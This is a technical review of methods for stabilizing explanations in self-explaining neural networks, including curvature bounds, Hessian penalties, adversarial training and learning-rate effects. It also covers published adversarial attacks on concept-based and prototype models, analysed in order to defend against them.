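Let κ be the largest curvature anywhere on the straight line between two inputs x and x′. Curvature at a point here means the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the most the gradient can change per unit of movement in any direction. Then

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ κ ‖x − x′‖

Each small step along the line changes the gradient by at most κ times the length of the step, and adding up the steps gives the bound. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this bound for any path between the inputs. It measures curvature by the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue, so its bound is looser. This bound also holds when the output changes, unlike the contour-line bound from 2019.

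The bound requires κ to cover the whole line. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) uses only the Hessian at x, which is an approximation for short distances. The function x + 0.1 sin(10x) from the previous section has a second derivative of zero at x = 0, so this approximation predicts no change in the slope, but the slope falls from 2 to 0 by x = 0.314. The second derivative reaches 10 in absolute value on the way, so the full bound allows a change of up to 3.14.

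In a SENN whose concepts are the raw features, the distance between the weights and the gradient is the robustness loss, r(x). The weights therefore satisfy

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ ≤ r(x) + κ ‖x − x′‖ + r(x′)

In the sine example from the second section, the model always predicts x₁ + x₂, so κ is already zero and lowering the curvature would not have helped. The robustness loss is 0 at (1, 1) and 2.85 at (1.0157, 1), and the weights change by the same amount between these points. A curvature method can stabilize built-in weights only if something else, such as the robustness loss, ties them to the gradient. With learned concepts, the bound applies to θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x) instead of the weights.

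### One unit, worked through

Consider a single unit, f(x) = a(wᵀx), where a is its activation function. Its gradient is a′(wᵀx)w, which always points along w and changes only in length. For this case Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the bound

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ max|a″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − x′‖

Take w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and a step of length 0.1 along w, placed where the gradient changes most.

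| Activation | Largest second derivative | Bound on the change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.096 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 4.24 |
| ReLU | No limit | None | 5 |

The sigmoid's gradient changes least in absolute terms, but it is also shorter. The change is 29% of the gradient's length in the middle of the step for the sigmoid, and 25% for softplus with β = 1.

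The formula suggests lowering the bound by using an activation that bends less or by keeping the network's parameters small. Halving w cuts the bound to a quarter, but for the same activation slope it also halves the gradient, so the relative change falls only by half.

### Smooth activations, weight decay and Hessian penalties

Dombrowski and colleagues had already proved a similar bound in 2020 for fully connected networks with many layers. It also depends on the activation's derivatives and the size of the parameters, but it multiplies the layers' norms together, so it grows very quickly with depth. For six layers with norms of 11 and softplus with β = 10, the bound exceeds a trillion. The convolutional networks they trained at similar settings had average norms of about 11, but their estimated Hessian norm was only about 90. The bound shows which changes should help, but it is too loose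 to be a useful guarantee for a particular network.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 tested three ways to reduce curvature. The first is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. The second replaces ReLU with softplus from the start of training. The third adds the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian to the training objective.

Computing the whole Hessian takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. A random vector avoids this:

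```
v = one standard normal random number per input value
s = v · gradient of f at x
u = gradient of s with respect to x        # equals H v
penalty = squared length of u
```

For f(x) = x₁x₂, the Hessian H has ones off the diagonal and zeros on it, so its squared Frobenius norm is 2. For a random vector v, the product Hv is (v₂, v₁), and its squared length, v₁² + v₂², also averages 2. Using one random vector per image, Dombrowski and colleagues got a relative error of only about 6%. Updating the network's parameters then requires differentiating once more through all of these calculations.

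Stability here is the correlation between each test image's gradient maps before and after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. All networks below the first row used the same moderate weight decay.

| Network | Accuracy | Correlation of gradient maps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| ReLU | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 88.84% | 0.49 |
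| Softplus, β = 1 | 86.80% | 0.63 |
| Softplus, β = 10, weak Hessian penalty | 88.24% | 0.73 |
| Softplus, β = 10, stronger Hessian penalty | 86.54% | 0.88 |

Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability, so there is little reason to leave it out. Beyond that, the Hessian penalty was the better choice, because the network with the stronger penalty was about as accurate as the one with β = 1 but had much steadier gradients. Accuracy differences of a percentage point or so mean little, because each setting had only one network and some runs went badly for no clear reason. With β = 0.5, for example, accuracy was 85.4% without the penalty, 78.1% with the weakest penalty and 85.8% with one ten times stronger.

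The test also used random noise, so it says more about ordinary image noise than about deliberate attacks.

A low β doesn't restrict what the network can compute. Multiplying the input of a softplus unit by ten and dividing its output by ten has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 10, so a network could undo the smoothing by adjusting its parameters. This did not happen in the experiments, where the parameter norms stayed about the same for different values of β. Weight decay makes such an adjustment less likely.

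During training, the Hessian penalty is computed only at the training inputs, while the bound depends on the curvature between them. The penalty also needs a smooth network. In an ordinary ReLU network, it is zero almost everywhere. In a SENN with a ReLU parametrizer, it penalizes curvature between the kinks but not at them.

Wang and colleagues found a way to keep ReLU by penalising the curvature of the prediction error instead of the score. With two classes, let s be the difference between their scores and p the probability of the correct class. Within a linear region, the largest eigenvalue of the error's Hessian is

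p(1 − p) ‖∇s‖²

and the general formula needs only the class probabilities and the gradients of the scores. They call the penalty smooth surface regularization. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for changes of up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels that would distort the explanations. Training with the penalty gave much steadier explanations than ordinary training on nearly every measure, and about as steady as adversarial training. A third method, which directly penalises changes in integrated gradients, gave the steadiest ones, but it trained slowly and lost accuracy.

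This penalty is poorly suited to built-in weights, however. Like the penalty of Qin and colleagues, it penalizes even a linear classifier. It also falls towards zero as the model becomes more confident, whether or not the scores become less curved.

Someone who shows users only a ranking of features may not need low curvature. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) describes exact Hessian penalties as very time-consuming and proposes widening the gaps between the features' importance scores instead. This works because, by the curvature bound, two gradient entries that differ by g cannot swap places within a distance of g/(√2·κ), although the scores themselves may still change. With κ = 2, a gap of 0.4 protects the order up to a distance of 0.14, and a gap of 0.001 protects it only up to 0.0004.

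### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each training image and trains the model on the altered image. It mainly protects predictions, but it can also make gradients more stable, because a model whose output barely reacts to small changes has short gradients near the training inputs. If no gradient there is longer than G, any two differ by at most 2G. Short gradients can still point in completely different directions, so this bound limits the absolute change in the gradient more than the relative change.

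In March 2026, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi tested the method on FMNIST (images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra smoothing block. The block blurs each channel of an early layer's output, recombines the blurred channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original output. Blurring should reduce the fine-grained fluctuations that reach the gradient, though the unblurred signal also continues through the network.

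Both versions of adversarial training made the gradient maps for the original and noisy images more similar, and the smoothing block increased the similarity further. The results were different for relative output stability, the measure from the third section that divides the change in the explanation by the change in the raw scores, so higher values are worse.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
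|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations change even when the scores hardly do. But their measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the scores, and adversarial training is designed to keep the scores constant. A smaller denominator may therefore account for part of the increase in the ratio, even if the explanation changes no more than before. The better results under noise fit this reading.

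In this comparison, smoothing removed only part of the increase, and on CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference. The type of filter also mattered. On Imagenette, blurring with a simple local average lowered the measure to 2.52, below its value under ordinary training.

In this study, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points on the two smaller datasets and by 25 on Imagenette. That loss would be too large for most applications if steadier explanations were the only benefit. Searching for adversarial examples also takes 20 to 40 gradient computations per training step.

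The researchers showed gradient maps from FMNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated their trust in the model's classification at 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the smoothed version's maps the easiest to understand. The students trusted the ordinarily trained model least, although it was the most accurate of the three. Their ratings show that clean maps are persuasive, which is a reason for caution if the maps will influence decisions.

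### Large learning rates

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue that raising it lowers the curvature with respect to the input, with almost no extra computation. They call this implicit curvature regularization.

Suppose that gradient descent is near a minimum where the training error is ½cw², with w the distance of one parameter from its best value and c the curvature. A step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηc)w. If c is larger than 2/η, each step moves the parameter farther from the minimum. With η = 0.5, for example, training can settle at a minimum where c = 3 but not at one where c = 5. Large learning rates therefore rule out sharply curved minima. Training close to this limit is called training at the edge of stability.

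The first layer connects that curvature, which concerns the parameters, to explanations, which depend on the input. This layer computes Wx. Let q be the gradient of the score with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to W then has norm ‖q‖ · ‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀq, which has norm at most ‖W‖ · ‖q‖. If small changes to W barely affect the score, q must be small, so small changes to x also barely affect the score unless W is large. Earlier work extends this relation to all layers.

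Mehrpanah and colleagues combine the two steps into a proposition. Of two networks trained with different constant learning rates, the one with the larger rate has, on average, an input Hessian whose largest eigenvalue is no greater, to a close approximation. They assume that

1. training is close to convergence and stable,
2. the loss is smooth in both the parameters and the input, and
3. a ratio that links the two kinds of curvature, built from the size of each layer's input and its sensitivity to the network's input, does not fall as the learning rate rises.

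They checked the third assumption only on a three-layer network for MNIST. The derivation also assumes squared error and plain stochastic gradient descent, so it does not cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which are used to train most transformers.

Even under these assumptions, the argument gives a reason to expect that a larger learning rate reduces curvature, but does not prove it. A larger learning rate lowers an upper bound on the curvature, which does not force the curvature itself down. According to the derivation, the gap between the curvature and this bound also shrinks as the learning rate rises. That works against the conclusion, because a smaller gap puts the curvature closer to the bound.

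Built-in weights, such as SENN's, raise a further problem for the proposition. It concerns explanations of the log-probability, whose Hessian has one part from the slopes of the scores and another from their curvature. The derivation drops the curvature part as negligible, but SENN's weights usually explain the score itself, whose Hessian consists only of that part.

The experiments are more persuasive than the proposition. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on Imagenette. They then searched for small changes to 500 images that would change the gradient's direction as much as possible while hardly changing the log-probabilities. Their sensitivity score is the distance between the gradients before and after the change, each rescaled to length 1, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

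| Training method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
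| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

For ResNet-50, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees between the two gradients, and 0.10 corresponds to about 6 degrees. Replacing the activation function after training made ResNet-50's explanations perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to chance level for ten classes.

Training with the large learning rate worked about as well as training with the penalty on the input gradient, which took roughly four times as long. The paper's name for this penalty, "explicit curvature regularization", is misleading because it penalises the squared length of the log-probability's gradient and does not involve the score's Hessian. The experiment therefore did not test a penalty like the one Dombrowski and colleagues used, which requires differentiating once more and should take even longer.

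The baseline probably exaggerates the gain. The researchers trained ResNet-50 at a learning rate of 0.005 in every row except the last, which used 0.5. They kept the other rates low because several of the methods diverged at higher ones. But 0.1 is a common starting value for this kind of network, and the baseline's accuracy of 77% suggests that the low rate hurt its performance. Someone who uses a well-tuned learning rate may already have most of the benefit.

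The transformer gained much less. A single large learning rate made its training unstable, so the researchers used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classifier. The resulting sensitivity was 0.07, the same as with a low learning rate and GELU, the smooth activation that vision transformers normally use.

Results on other datasets were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of a smaller ResNet from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training reached 0.18 and a smooth activation 0.08. Integrated gradients became slightly less stable, as their sensitivity rose from 0.11 to 0.14. On STL-10, which has little training data, a small transformer's sensitivity fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65.

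### The limit for attention weights

Attention weights are also relevance weights that the network computes for each input, but they are not gradients, so the curvature bound does not apply to them. In a standard transformer, an operation called softmax makes them positive and scales them to sum to one. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of attention weights depends on their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. Entropy is highest when all positions get the same weight and zero when one position gets all the weight.

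The largest possible change in the attention weights shrinks as the lowest attainable entropy rises. Suppose a layer attends to two positions. If its entropy can fall to zero, an attack could move the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the entropy can never fall below 0.5, each weight must stay between about 0.2 and 0.8, and the distance is at most 0.85. If the entropy must stay at its maximum of 0.69, both weights are fixed at 0.5.

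Large learning rates let the parameters that produce the attention scores grow, and an earlier theorem shows that the lowest attainable entropy can then fall exponentially. The same method that steadies gradients can therefore make attention weights less stable. This argument assumes that an attacker can produce any set of weights the entropy allows, which is not always possible. For example, a layer that always attends to the first position has zero entropy, but its weights never change.

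On Imagenette, the large learning rate did backfire. The sensitivity of attention weights averaged over all layers rose from 0.03 to 0.11, and that of attention rollout, which traces attention back through the layers, rose from 0.12 to 0.35. Only the sensitivity of the final layer's weights stayed the same, at 0.14. But the baseline was steady partly because its weights were nearly uniform across the image and so carried little information about it. Their average entropy was 5.26 out of a possible 5.27.

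The researchers then replaced softmax with unnormalized kernel attention, which passes the layer's internal vectors through a fixed function and multiplies them, without rescaling the results to sum to one. The large learning rate now lowered the sensitivity of three of the five attention-based explanations, including the final layer's weights (from 0.47 to 0.33) and rollout (from 0.29 to 0.17). The sensitivity of the averaged weights stayed at 0.09, and that of an explanation combining attention with gradients rose from 0.73 to 1.01.

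Removing softmax restored the benefit of a large learning rate for some explanations, but it did not produce the most stable ones. The final layer's weights were still more than twice as sensitive as with softmax and a low learning rate. The benefit appeared only when the fixed function was GELU. Removing softmax also changes the architecture, so training can't start from a standard pretrained transformer.

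Softmax does not always block the benefit either. On CIFAR-10, a large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of a small softmax transformer's final-layer weights from 0.91 to almost zero, while rollout became slightly more sensitive. On STL-10, rollout's sensitivity rose from 0.12 to 0.61 with kernel attention. Entropy partly explains how attention weights behave, but it does not reliably predict how a given change in training will affect them.

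### Choosing a method

None of these experiments used a SENN. With a SENN, it makes sense to start by combining the robustness loss with changes that take almost no extra work: a smooth activation in the parametrizer, moderate weight decay and a well-tuned learning rate. If a search for the worst neighbour still finds large changes in the relevance weights, the most direct next step is a Hessian penalty on the score. In the table, "gradients" includes built-in weights only if training has matched them to the gradient of the score.

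| Method | Extra training cost | Effect on accuracy in the tests | What it steadies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate weight decay | Almost none | CIFAR-10: 85.8% to 88.6% | Gradients |
| Softplus from the start | Small | CIFAR-10: no loss at β = 10, about 2 points at β = 1 | Gradients |
| Hessian penalty with random vectors | High: two more differentiations | CIFAR-10: 0.6 points for the weak penalty, 2.3 for the stronger one | Gradients |
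| Smooth surface regularization | Moderate: gradients of all class scores | No significant loss, according to Wang and colleagues | Gradients, mainly of the prediction error or probability |
| Penalty on the input gradient | About four times the training time | ResNet-50: 77% to 84%, from a weak baseline | Gradients of the log-probability |
| Adversarial training, with or without smoothing | One extra gradient computation per step in the tests by Mehrpanah and colleagues, 20 to 40 in those by Bhusal and colleagues | No loss on Imagenette in the tests by Mehrpanah and colleagues, losses of 10 to 30 points in those by Bhusal and colleagues | Gradients under input noise, less clearly relative to the scores |
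| Large learning rate | Almost none | ResNet-50: 77% to 83%, from a weak baseline | Gradients of the log-probability; softmax attention may get worse |
| Large learning rate with kernel attention | New architecture, trained from scratch | Similar to softmax on the larger datasets, according to Mehrpanah and colleagues | Some attention-based explanations, only with GELU |

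## Attacking the whole explanation, including the concepts

The penalties in the last two sections stabilize the relevance weights or the model's gradient. But when a SENN learns its concepts, users see each weight next to its concept's value. A tiny perturbation of the input can greatly change the concept values while barely affecting the weights, and tests that measure only θ(x) can't detect this.

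### Constant weights with unstable concepts

Take a model with one input x, the constant weights 2 and 1, and the concepts

h₁(x) = cos²(100x) and h₂(x) = 2 sin²(100x)

h₁ contributes 2 cos²(100x) and h₂ contributes 2 sin²(100x), so the prediction is 2 for every x. The whole prediction comes from h₁ at x = 0 and from h₂ at x = 0.0157.

This model scores perfectly on every test of the weights. The weights never change, so the ratio of their change to the change in the concepts is zero. The robustness loss is also zero everywhere, because it measures only the effect that passes through the weights. The prediction is constant, so its curvature is zero too.

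The stability condition in SENN's definition doesn't protect against such attacks either, because it limits the change in θ only relative to the change in h. Recent applications still use this definition. Nowosadko and colleagues, for example, describe local stability as similar attributions for inputs with similar concept values.

### Giving a nine the concepts of a two

Zheng and colleagues turned this gap into an attack. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST, using the original implementation. Given an image x of a nine and a target image t of a two, they searched for an altered nine, x*, that minimises

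‖h(x*) − h(t)‖ + μ · (classification error of x* for the label "nine")

The first term pulls the concept values towards those of the two, and the second penalises drift from the original label. The search used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and moves any pixel that has changed by more than 0.3 back to that limit.

In their example, the model still classified the altered image as a nine, but its concept values were close to those of the two. The weights were "generally unaffected". Zheng and colleagues had expected the weights to respond as if the image showed a two, and they could not explain why they didn't. They give no figures for the weights, and their search did not target them, so the experiment doesn't show that θ would withstand an attack aimed at it.

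This SENN still classifies the image as a nine when it has roughly the concept values of a two and the weights of a nine. Much of the decision therefore seems to depend on the weights, which the parametrizer computes from all the pixels.

To test the attack on the whole test set, Zheng and colleagues measured three distances between concept vectors for each image:

- from the image to the nearest other image of the same digit,
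- from the image to the nearest image of a different digit, and
- from the altered image to the nearest of 100 randomly chosen target images of different digits.

Before the attack, images of the same digit were much closer together than images of different digits. After it, an altered image was typically closer to some image of another digit than the original had been to its nearest neighbour of the same digit. This comparison is conservative because the attack had at most 100 images to target, while the same-digit distance is the smallest over roughly 1,000 images.

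The attack could change the concepts in many ways without changing the predicted label. If the weights stay constant, the 12 concept values determine only nine independent differences between the ten class scores, so the concepts can move in at least three independent directions without changing any class probability. An attack that only has to preserve the label can also change the probabilities.

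A limit of 0.3 is large for MNIST. If pixels run from 0 to 1, it is about 76 of the 255 grey levels, nearly ten times the limit of 8 that Ghorbani and colleagues used on photographs. It can turn the black background visibly grey. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 8.4, and two randomly chosen MNIST digits are about 10 apart. People can still read the digit, so its explanation should not become that of a two, but the changes are visible. An MNIST robustness test in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) keeps pixel changes below 0.1.

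Zheng and colleagues do not say which scale their 0.3 refers to. If it applies to standardized pixels, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used, it equals about 0.09 on the original scale, or 24 grey levels, and the attack is much more impressive.

Some evidence suggests that the attack also works with a limit below 0.3. Günther, Höhn and Schnuck repeated the three measurements with a limit of 0.2 in a student project, *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. For an ordinary SENN, altered images were about as close to another digit as unaltered images were to their own.

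### A perfect stability score for PrototypeDL

Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, a 2018 design by Oscar Li and colleagues that explains a prediction by comparing the image with learned examples called prototypes. The concepts h(x) are the distances between a compressed version of the image and each prototype. A final layer turns these distances into class scores using the same weights for every image. Because these weights never change, PrototypeDL's local Lipschitz estimate is zero at every input, the best possible score.

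The test network had 15 prototypes. The attack increased the average distance to prototypes of the correct digit and reduced the average distance to all the others, again with a limit of 0.3. It included a penalty for changing the label and another for making the distances large overall. Zheng and colleagues print all the distances for five images:

| Digit | Nearest prototype of the same digit, before | The same, after | Nearest prototype of any digit, after |
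|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.12 | a 0, at 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.73 | a 2, at 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.78 | a 0, at 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.95 | a 7, at 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.91 | a 0, at 0.76 |

In four of the five cases, the network classified the digit correctly, but the prototype nearest to the image showed a different digit. In the fifth, the attack moved a seven much closer to the wrong prototypes relative to the right ones, but the nearest prototype was still a seven. Over the whole test set, nearly all unaltered images were closer on average to prototypes of their own digit than to those of any other. After the attack, the distances to the correct digit and to the closest wrong digit had almost the same distribution.

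Part of the contradiction comes from reading the distances without the weights. The weighted distances still add up to the highest score for the correct digit, so a table of contributions would show how the network reached its answer. But those contributions would also have changed a great deal, and a prototype network is appealing because people can simply look at the most similar example.

Anyone who controls a later prototype network can manipulate its explanations. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with parts of car photographs. The explanations then matched a bird's eye with a headlight, while accuracy stayed at around 85% for the larger models.

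### Erasing and inventing concepts

Concept bottleneck models learn their concepts from human labels, so errors in the concepts are easier to identify. These models use the same function to turn concepts into a class for every image. Since they have no input-dependent weights, attacks on them are relevant only to the encoder of a SENN.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), the first attacks that altered the input of such models came from Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. All their attacks have to keep the predicted class the same:

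- Erasure makes the model miss a concept that it had found in the image.
- Introduction adds concepts that it had not found.
- Confounding does both at once.

They used three datasets. The first was MNIST with 12 concepts, ten of which name the digit and two of which record whether its printed form has curved or straight lines. CUB has photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour. OAI has knee X-rays with ten medical measurements, from which the model predicts the severity of arthritis. They attacked up to 500 test images from each dataset, excluding those where the model already got the class or too many concepts wrong.

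The table shows how often erasure succeeded. Joint training fits both parts of the model together. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then leaves it unchanged. Two-stage training fits only the encoder for the first half of the epochs, then the whole model at a lower learning rate. The last two rows add adversarial training, which searches for a small change to each image that makes the concept predictions as wrong as possible, then trains the model to predict the right concepts despite that change.

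| Training | MNIST | CUB | OAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Two-stage | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, adversarial | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Two-stage, adversarial | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An ordinary attack that did not target the concepts erased only 4%, 1% and 0% of them from the jointly trained models, so a standard robustness test would have missed almost all of the problem.

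Against the jointly trained model, the introduction attack worked best on MNIST, where it added 114% as many concepts as the image originally had. On CUB it added 33%. The full defence, which combines two-stage and adversarial training, lowered these figures to 13% on MNIST and 23% on CUB, although another table in the paper gives 7% for the same CUB test. Sinha and colleagues did not run this attack on the X-rays, whose concepts are continuous measurements.

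For confounding, the overlap between the sets of concepts before and after the attack was measured as the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in either. On CUB, this overlap was 0.20 for joint training and 0.54 with the full defence, so even the defended model lost or gained almost half of the combined set. On the X-rays, the average change in a concept fell from 0.57 to 0.0019.

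That last drop is suspiciously large. Training and testing used similar gradient searches, so the network may only have learned to make that kind of search fail, like the jagged networks described two sections ago. Testing the defended model with a stronger attack would show whether this happened.

Most of the protection comes from adversarial training. Two-stage training alone left erasure rates above 50% on all three datasets. In the paper's text, the defence trains on the concept errors of the altered images, but in the pseudocode it trains on their class errors. Only the version in the text directly protects the concepts.

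The defence clearly reduced accuracy on CUB, where the class error rose from 21% with two-stage training to 28% and the concept error from 11% to 18%. On MNIST, the class error rose from 1% to 2%, and on the X-rays the error in the severity grade rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

The size of the changes is hard to compare with those in other work. Sinha and colleagues state limits of 0.2 for CUB, 30 for MNIST and 10 for OAI without explaining the units, although their algorithm keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1. Their erasure search also takes at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so it can't change a pixel by more than 0.1.

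### Limiting how fast the concepts change

One remedy that Zheng and colleagues suggest is a stability condition on the concepts themselves. Suppose the concepts change by at most L_h per unit of change in the input, and the weights by at most L_θ per unit of change in the concepts. The change in the contributions between x and x′ is then at most

(max |θᵢ(x)| + L_θ · max |hᵢ(x′)|) · L_h · ‖x − x′‖

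For example, if the weights are at most 3, the concepts are at most 1, L_θ = 2 and L_h = 5, then changing the input by 0.01 changes the contributions by at most 0.25. In the model with the cosine and sine concepts, L_h is about 224, which is why constant weights did not help.

The same inequality limits an attacker, who must change the input by at least δ/L_h to move the concepts by a distance δ, as *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* points out. When the encoder is more sensitive in some directions than in others, a larger change in the concepts can take a smaller change in the input, contrary to the paper's claim that it always takes a larger one. If h(x) = (10x₁, x₂), changing the first concept by 2 takes an input change of 0.2, while changing the second by 1 takes an input change of 1. The paper's defence does not limit L_h, since its stability penalty acts only on the layer that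 turns concepts into classes.

With a penalty on the slopes of h, training can lower L_h without changing any contribution, by shrinking the concepts and enlarging the weights to match. The concepts therefore need a fixed scale, such as a standard deviation of 1 across each batch. The penalty also favours concepts that barely respond to the image, so training must still require that the image can be reconstructed from its concepts.

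### Adversarial training without concept labels

Zheng and colleagues also suggest adversarial training of the encoder. SENN's concepts have no human labels, but the method of Sinha and colleagues can use the concepts of the unaltered image as the target instead. Each training step searches for the nearby x* that maximises ‖h(x*) − h(x)‖, then updates the network to reduce that distance along with its usual losses. The concepts need a fixed scale here too, or the network could reduce the distance by shrinking them. Penalising the difference in contributions instead trains the encoder and the parametrizer together, and rescaling can't reduce that penalty.

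Protecting only the class prediction can make the explanation easier to attack. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) describes a model that first recognises attributes such as colour and shape, then computes the probability of each class from them. The improved version counts an unlikely combination of attributes as evidence for a class if it differs from the class's usual attributes in only a few places. If an attack makes the model recognise a no-entry sign as blue instead of red, the prediction can remain "no entry". This makes the prediction more robust, but it also lets an attacker change the displayed attributes with less risk of changing the class.

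### Siamese training

Siamese training passes several images through the same encoder and compares the results. In their student project, Günther, Höhn and Schnuck used three images at a time: the one to classify, another of the same class and one of a different class. Training pulled the concepts of the two same-class images together and pushed those of the other image away. It also included a stability penalty on the concepts, as Zheng and colleagues had suggested.

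With pixel changes of up to 0.2, the distance between altered images and other digits stayed much larger than the distance between images of the same digit. The attack therefore rarely gave an image the concepts of another digit. But siamese training directly reduces distances within a class and increases those between classes, so some improvement on this measure is unsurprising. An image's concepts may still change substantially without leaving its class. The students also introduced the siamese loss and the stability penalty together, so their results don't show which one helped.

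A more serious problem is that the method rewards concepts that are the same for all images of a class. If it fully succeeded, a seven with a crossbar and one without would get identical concept values, and the explanation would contain little beyond the predicted class. *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (2024) partly avoids this with a related loss, which makes concept values similar for altered copies of the same image and different for copies of other images. The concepts can therefore still include the crossbar, though the choice of alterations determines which differences the concept values leave out.

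### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies measure concept stability separately from prediction stability, but few look at models with input-dependent weights. In *Interpretable but Fragile?* (September 2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared concept bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers on generated images. They recorded how many concepts changed in the generated image, how far the model's concept values moved, and whether its prediction changed. The first measurement is a useful control, because a change in the concept values is a fault only if the image still shows the same concepts.

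On generated images of birds, the bottleneck model changed its prediction more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength tested, although the difference was statistically clear only when five concepts changed. Changes in prediction were more closely related to how far the model's concept values moved than to how many concepts changed. On an easier dataset of ten everyday categories, both models were almost perfectly stable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretability alone does not make a model robust. They tested only bottlenecks added to already trained networks, so models that learn their concepts from the start may behave differently.

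In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) audited concepts in retinal images using controlled disturbances instead of attacks. They compared a segmentation model with a vision-language model and scored stability and faithfulness separately. The segmentation model located the concepts better, while the vision-language model was more stable under some image artefacts and more faithful for blood vessels, differences that a single overall score would have hidden.

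The problem also affects concepts extracted from language models. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) shows that these concepts can often be manipulated by changing a single token, with little effect on the language model's own activations.

### Testing concepts, weights and contributions separately

A SENN with learned concepts needs three measurements: how much h changes for a small change in x, how much θ changes relative to the change in h, and how much the contributions change for a small change in x. The table compares the sine example from the second section, the model with the cosine and sine concepts, and a model with one concept whose value rises from 1 to 2 while its weight falls from 2 to 1.

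| Model | Change in h | Change in θ per unit of change in h | Change in contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine in the weights | 0.016 | 182 | 2.86 |
| Cosine and sine concepts | 2.24 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Concept and weight offset each other | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, a user who sees the concept and its weight would get a different explanation, but measuring only the contributions would not detect this instability.

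Before testing, the modeller standardizes the concepts and adjusts the weights to match. The test then searches for a separate worst neighbour for each measurement, because an attack on the concepts can leave the weights alone:

```
for each test input x:
    for each goal in (change in h,
                      change in θ / change in h,
                      change in contributions):
        for each of several random starts x′ near x:
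            repeat:
                move x′ to raise the goal,
                    with a penalty for changing the score
                move x′ back inside the neighbourhood
            discard x′ if its class changed
                or its score moved too far
        keep the remaining x′ with the highest goal
        record the changes in h, θ, contributions and score there
```

The search for the largest ratio needs a minimum change in h, for example 0.01 standard deviations, to avoid dividing by almost zero. A separate search should look for large changes in θ while h stays nearly the same, since the minimum excludes these cases from the first search. For images, it makes sense to repeat the whole test at several limits, such as 2, 8 and 24 grey levels, and to have people check that the altered images still show the same things.

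The results should also be compared with how much the concepts normally vary, measured by the distance from each image's concepts to those of its nearest neighbour in the same class. If the attack moves the concepts less than this distance, the change is probably harmless. The report should give the share of images whose concepts end up closer to another class than to their own.

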